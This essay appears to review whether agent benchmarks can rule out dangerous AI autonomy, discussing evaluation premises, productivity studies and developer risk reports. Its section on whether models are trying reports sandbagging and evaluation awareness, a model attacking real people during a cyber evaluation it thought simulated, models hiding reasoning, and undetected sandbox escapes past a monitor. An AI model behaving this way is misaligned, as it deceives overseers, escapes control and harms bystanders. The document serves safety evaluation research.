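| Borrowed answers | GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible | Ruling in: the agent did the work itself |
| Tidy tasks | The benchmark describes a fault precisely, but a librarian would write one vague sentence | Ruling in: the tasks are like the real work |
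| Unsuitable scaffold | GPT-5.4 scored 51% in CORE-Agent and 95% in Codex CLI | Ruling out: the model could use its ability |
| Short budget | Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 with three hours instead of 45 minutes | Ruling out: scores had levelled off |
| Over-strict grader | A test required a function name that the task never mentioned | Ruling out: good work would pass |
| Deliberate underperformance | A model fails on purpose to avoid restrictions (hypothetical) | Ruling out: the model was trying |

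A benchmark with known faults can still be good evidence either that an agent can do a task or that it can't, because an error that weakens one conclusion can strengthen the other. If an agent fails even with a lenient grader, it almost certainly did not complete the task. If it succeeds in a poor scaffold, it would probably do at least as well in a good one.

Ruling out an ability is usually harder than demonstrating it. A single genuine success shows that an agent can sometimes do a task, but an agent that fails repeatedly might still succeed with a different scaffold. For example, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and then sees it fail a test. If the test would reveal the ability only if all four premises hold, and each has an independent 90% chance of holding, the test would detect the ability in a model that has it 66% of the time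 (0.9⁴). The failure should then lower the evaluator's estimate from 30% to about 13%. If each premise were 99% certain, the estimate would fall to about 2%.

### Tasks that need judgement

Most agent benchmarks use tasks that a program can grade, and such tasks may not be representative of real work. For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR added AI research tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. METR staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

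Models did much better relative to people on the coding tasks in the same update, so success at coding is weak evidence of success at choosing what to study. METR staff presumably also reject many of the evaluations that people propose, so the evaluation-design result would be easier to interpret with a human baseline like the one METR used for code review.

One likely reason for the gap is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check for success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

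Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that models can be worse at a kind of task without improving at it slowly. His examples include a benchmark from the non-profit Redwood Research that compares models' scores for conceptual arguments with experts' scores. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a set of legal tasks from the company Harvey, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks. Results on the judgement tasks are therefore a reason not to conclude that today's models can do research autonomously, but they offer little assurance that models released a year from now won't be able to.

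### Measuring work directly

Studying real work directly is another way to test whether a score carries over to it. In a METR experiment from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on their tasks when they used AI tools. During those months, the longest time horizon on METR's benchmark reached 110 minutes. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because time horizons compare agents with people who are new to the code, while these developers knew their projects well.

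METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools from August 2025, but the results were unreliable. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) says the main problem was that more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers probably benefit most from the tools, so leaving them out makes the tools look less useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it could not reliably measure the time spent on each task when developers ran several agents at once.

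METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which everyone worked on the same task, speeding up a script that trains a language model. METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

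Since nobody had to work without AI, the design removes the main reason developers had for declining to take part. But the speed-up is relative to another model, not to working without AI. It also depends on how quickly progress slows. If the Opus group had cut the running time by 60% after four hours and by 64% after eight, a model that reached 64% in 4.4 hours would count as 1.8 times as fast, even though it was only about 4 points ahead at that moment. The pilot covers a single task with an easily measured result. People also directed the work throughout, so it is evidence about AI assistance more than about autonomy.

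OpenAI and Google have published figures on how well agents perform when their own staff use them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared these figures with time horizons he projected from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, and for matching models, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He projected a horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

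These are Naam's projections, not METR's measurements, but a rough check with METR's figures also leaves a large gap. If METR's 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, the 27-hour horizon from November corresponds to about 4.5 to 7 hours at 80%. That is more than 20 times as long as 12 minutes.

Some of this gap may not reflect a lack of ability. Naam responds to the objection that some real requests are impossible. If nobody could complete 15% of them, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and it might manage that only on very short tasks. Staff may also write hasty instructions or abandon an attempt that would have worked with another prompt. Internal data are good evidence of how reliably people get useful work from agents, but they don't show the most an agent could do.

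In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This can be true despite the short horizons above, because an agent can complete some well-defined tasks that take days and still fail on many short, messy ones. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The announcement therefore supports the claim that the system can do long tasks under direction, but not that it can run a research project unaided.

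### Whether the model is trying

An AI model is *sandbagging* when it deliberately performs below its ability, as a person might fail a test if they expected to lose a privilege by doing well. If a model could sandbag without anyone noticing, a low score would no longer rule out a capability, however good the scaffold, time budget and grader were.

A model would first need to recognize tests to sandbag only in them. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, not how much it can do.

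The 96% does not by itself show underperformance. A model can consider that something might be a test without concluding that it is one. It would also need a reason to score badly, and would have to act on it and fail in a way that looked genuine. A model that suspects a test might equally try harder.

The figure also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use. If the model considered the possibility of a test in 90% of ordinary conversations too, it would detect tests with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.10. Its Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) would then be 0.06, close to guessing. If it considered the possibility in 5% of ordinary conversations, J would be 0.91, and the model could behave very differently in the two settings.

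The effect of awareness therefore needs to be measured separately, as the blogger cheema argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audits, and a judge model scored each transcript for awareness of being tested. The judge linked that awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures are stronger evidence than the 96%, because they concern what the model did as well as what it considered. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed or by how much. A choice could be to refuse a harmful request, which has nothing to do with hiding an ability.

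A more direct experiment would give a model the same tasks with and without signs of a test. If the model solved 60% without the signs and 45% with them, evaluators would have good evidence that it underperforms when it suspects a test. Removing the signs is the difficult part. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test.

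A model can show its full ability even when it believes its setting is artificial. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, which thought it was in a simulation, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation.

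Evaluators mostly look for sandbagging by reading the model's reasoning. For GPT-5, METR used AI to review the reasoning and also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to answer. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading.

This approach works less well if a model can reason without writing anything down. AISI tested the difficulty of the maths problems that models could solve without written working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, but struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Because the tests used explicit instructions, they don't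 show how often models do this unprompted.

AISI also had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated test environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

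Deliberately failing a test in a convincing way and escaping a sandbox take different skills, but evaluators need good monitoring to detect either. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A review that finds nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of honest effort than it was for GPT-5 in 2025.

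### How developers and outside reviewers decide

AI companies' safety policies name a dangerous level of ability and require further precautions unless the company can show that its models are below that level. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous research abilities in earlier models. Anthropic's February risk report on automated research instead relied substantially on internal evaluations, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

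In its original review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. METR criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. A lack of such reports is more informative when more people have used the model, but this evidence is available only after release.

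In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its progress substantially but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. There, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2x, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

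METR published that review alongside its November assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment and held about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which includes computing power used for training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, analyses of how much AI speeds up research, and forecasts for a future model.

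The main public number still came from benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On that index, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: the scores of older Anthropic models may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

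The other evidence helped METR interpret this number. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. A benchmark trend alone could not separate those causes. But METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

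On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR had already concluded from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold. A threshold that covers expected progress relies more on forecasts, because benchmarks can only test existing models.

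OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers how much the company's staff use agents, how researchers divide their time, how much code they change and how many experiments they run, alongside a capability index. More code and more experiments are signs of activity, but they don't show that the research is better.

Official guidance now addresses some of the premises needed to rule out an ability. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to using state-of-the-art elicitation to reduce the risk of missing an ability or being deceived by the model. They also commit to matching the scaffolds and tools that real users would have, and to reporting on their evaluations to the EU's AI Office. Signing the chapter and following NIST's guidance on benchmark evaluations are both voluntary. AISI's *Towards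 technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute wants to help develop technical standards with the industry rather than impose requirements.

### Can benchmarks still rule out dangerous autonomy?

One argument against relying on benchmarks is that they quickly become too easy. Ruling out a capability depends on the top of the range of plausible results, and for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, the top of the 95% interval was already about five times the central estimate. Longer tasks would narrow the range, but having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of skilled work. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the leading models would outgrow tasks four times as long as they can now manage in about seven months. Models' awareness of being tested also makes low scores harder to trust.

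A benchmark can rule out a complex ability by testing a simpler one it depends on. A model that can't reliably find and fix a fault in a small program, even with a good scaffold and plenty of time, could not run a software project by itself. This method works well for small or old models, which fail at many simple tasks and are less able to deceive evaluators. For leading models, tasks that need judgement may serve the same purpose. If a model can't design one useful evaluation after evaluators have made a serious effort to elicit its best work, it can't yet replace the people who design them.

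The alternatives to benchmarks also have weaknesses. Surveys depend on staff judging a model accurately, experiments with people take a long time, and internal company data are often secret. Outsiders can repeat a benchmark test. METR agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.6 partly because of its own evaluations, when Anthropic's survey had not persuaded it.

Benchmarks are therefore enough to rule out dangerous autonomy in models far below the threshold. For the leading models, evaluators also need evidence about effort and performance in real work. Even showing that a model can't work alone may not be enough. In its review of the February risk report, METR objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation of research, although AI could substantially speed up research and contribute to the same risks while people still did part of the work.
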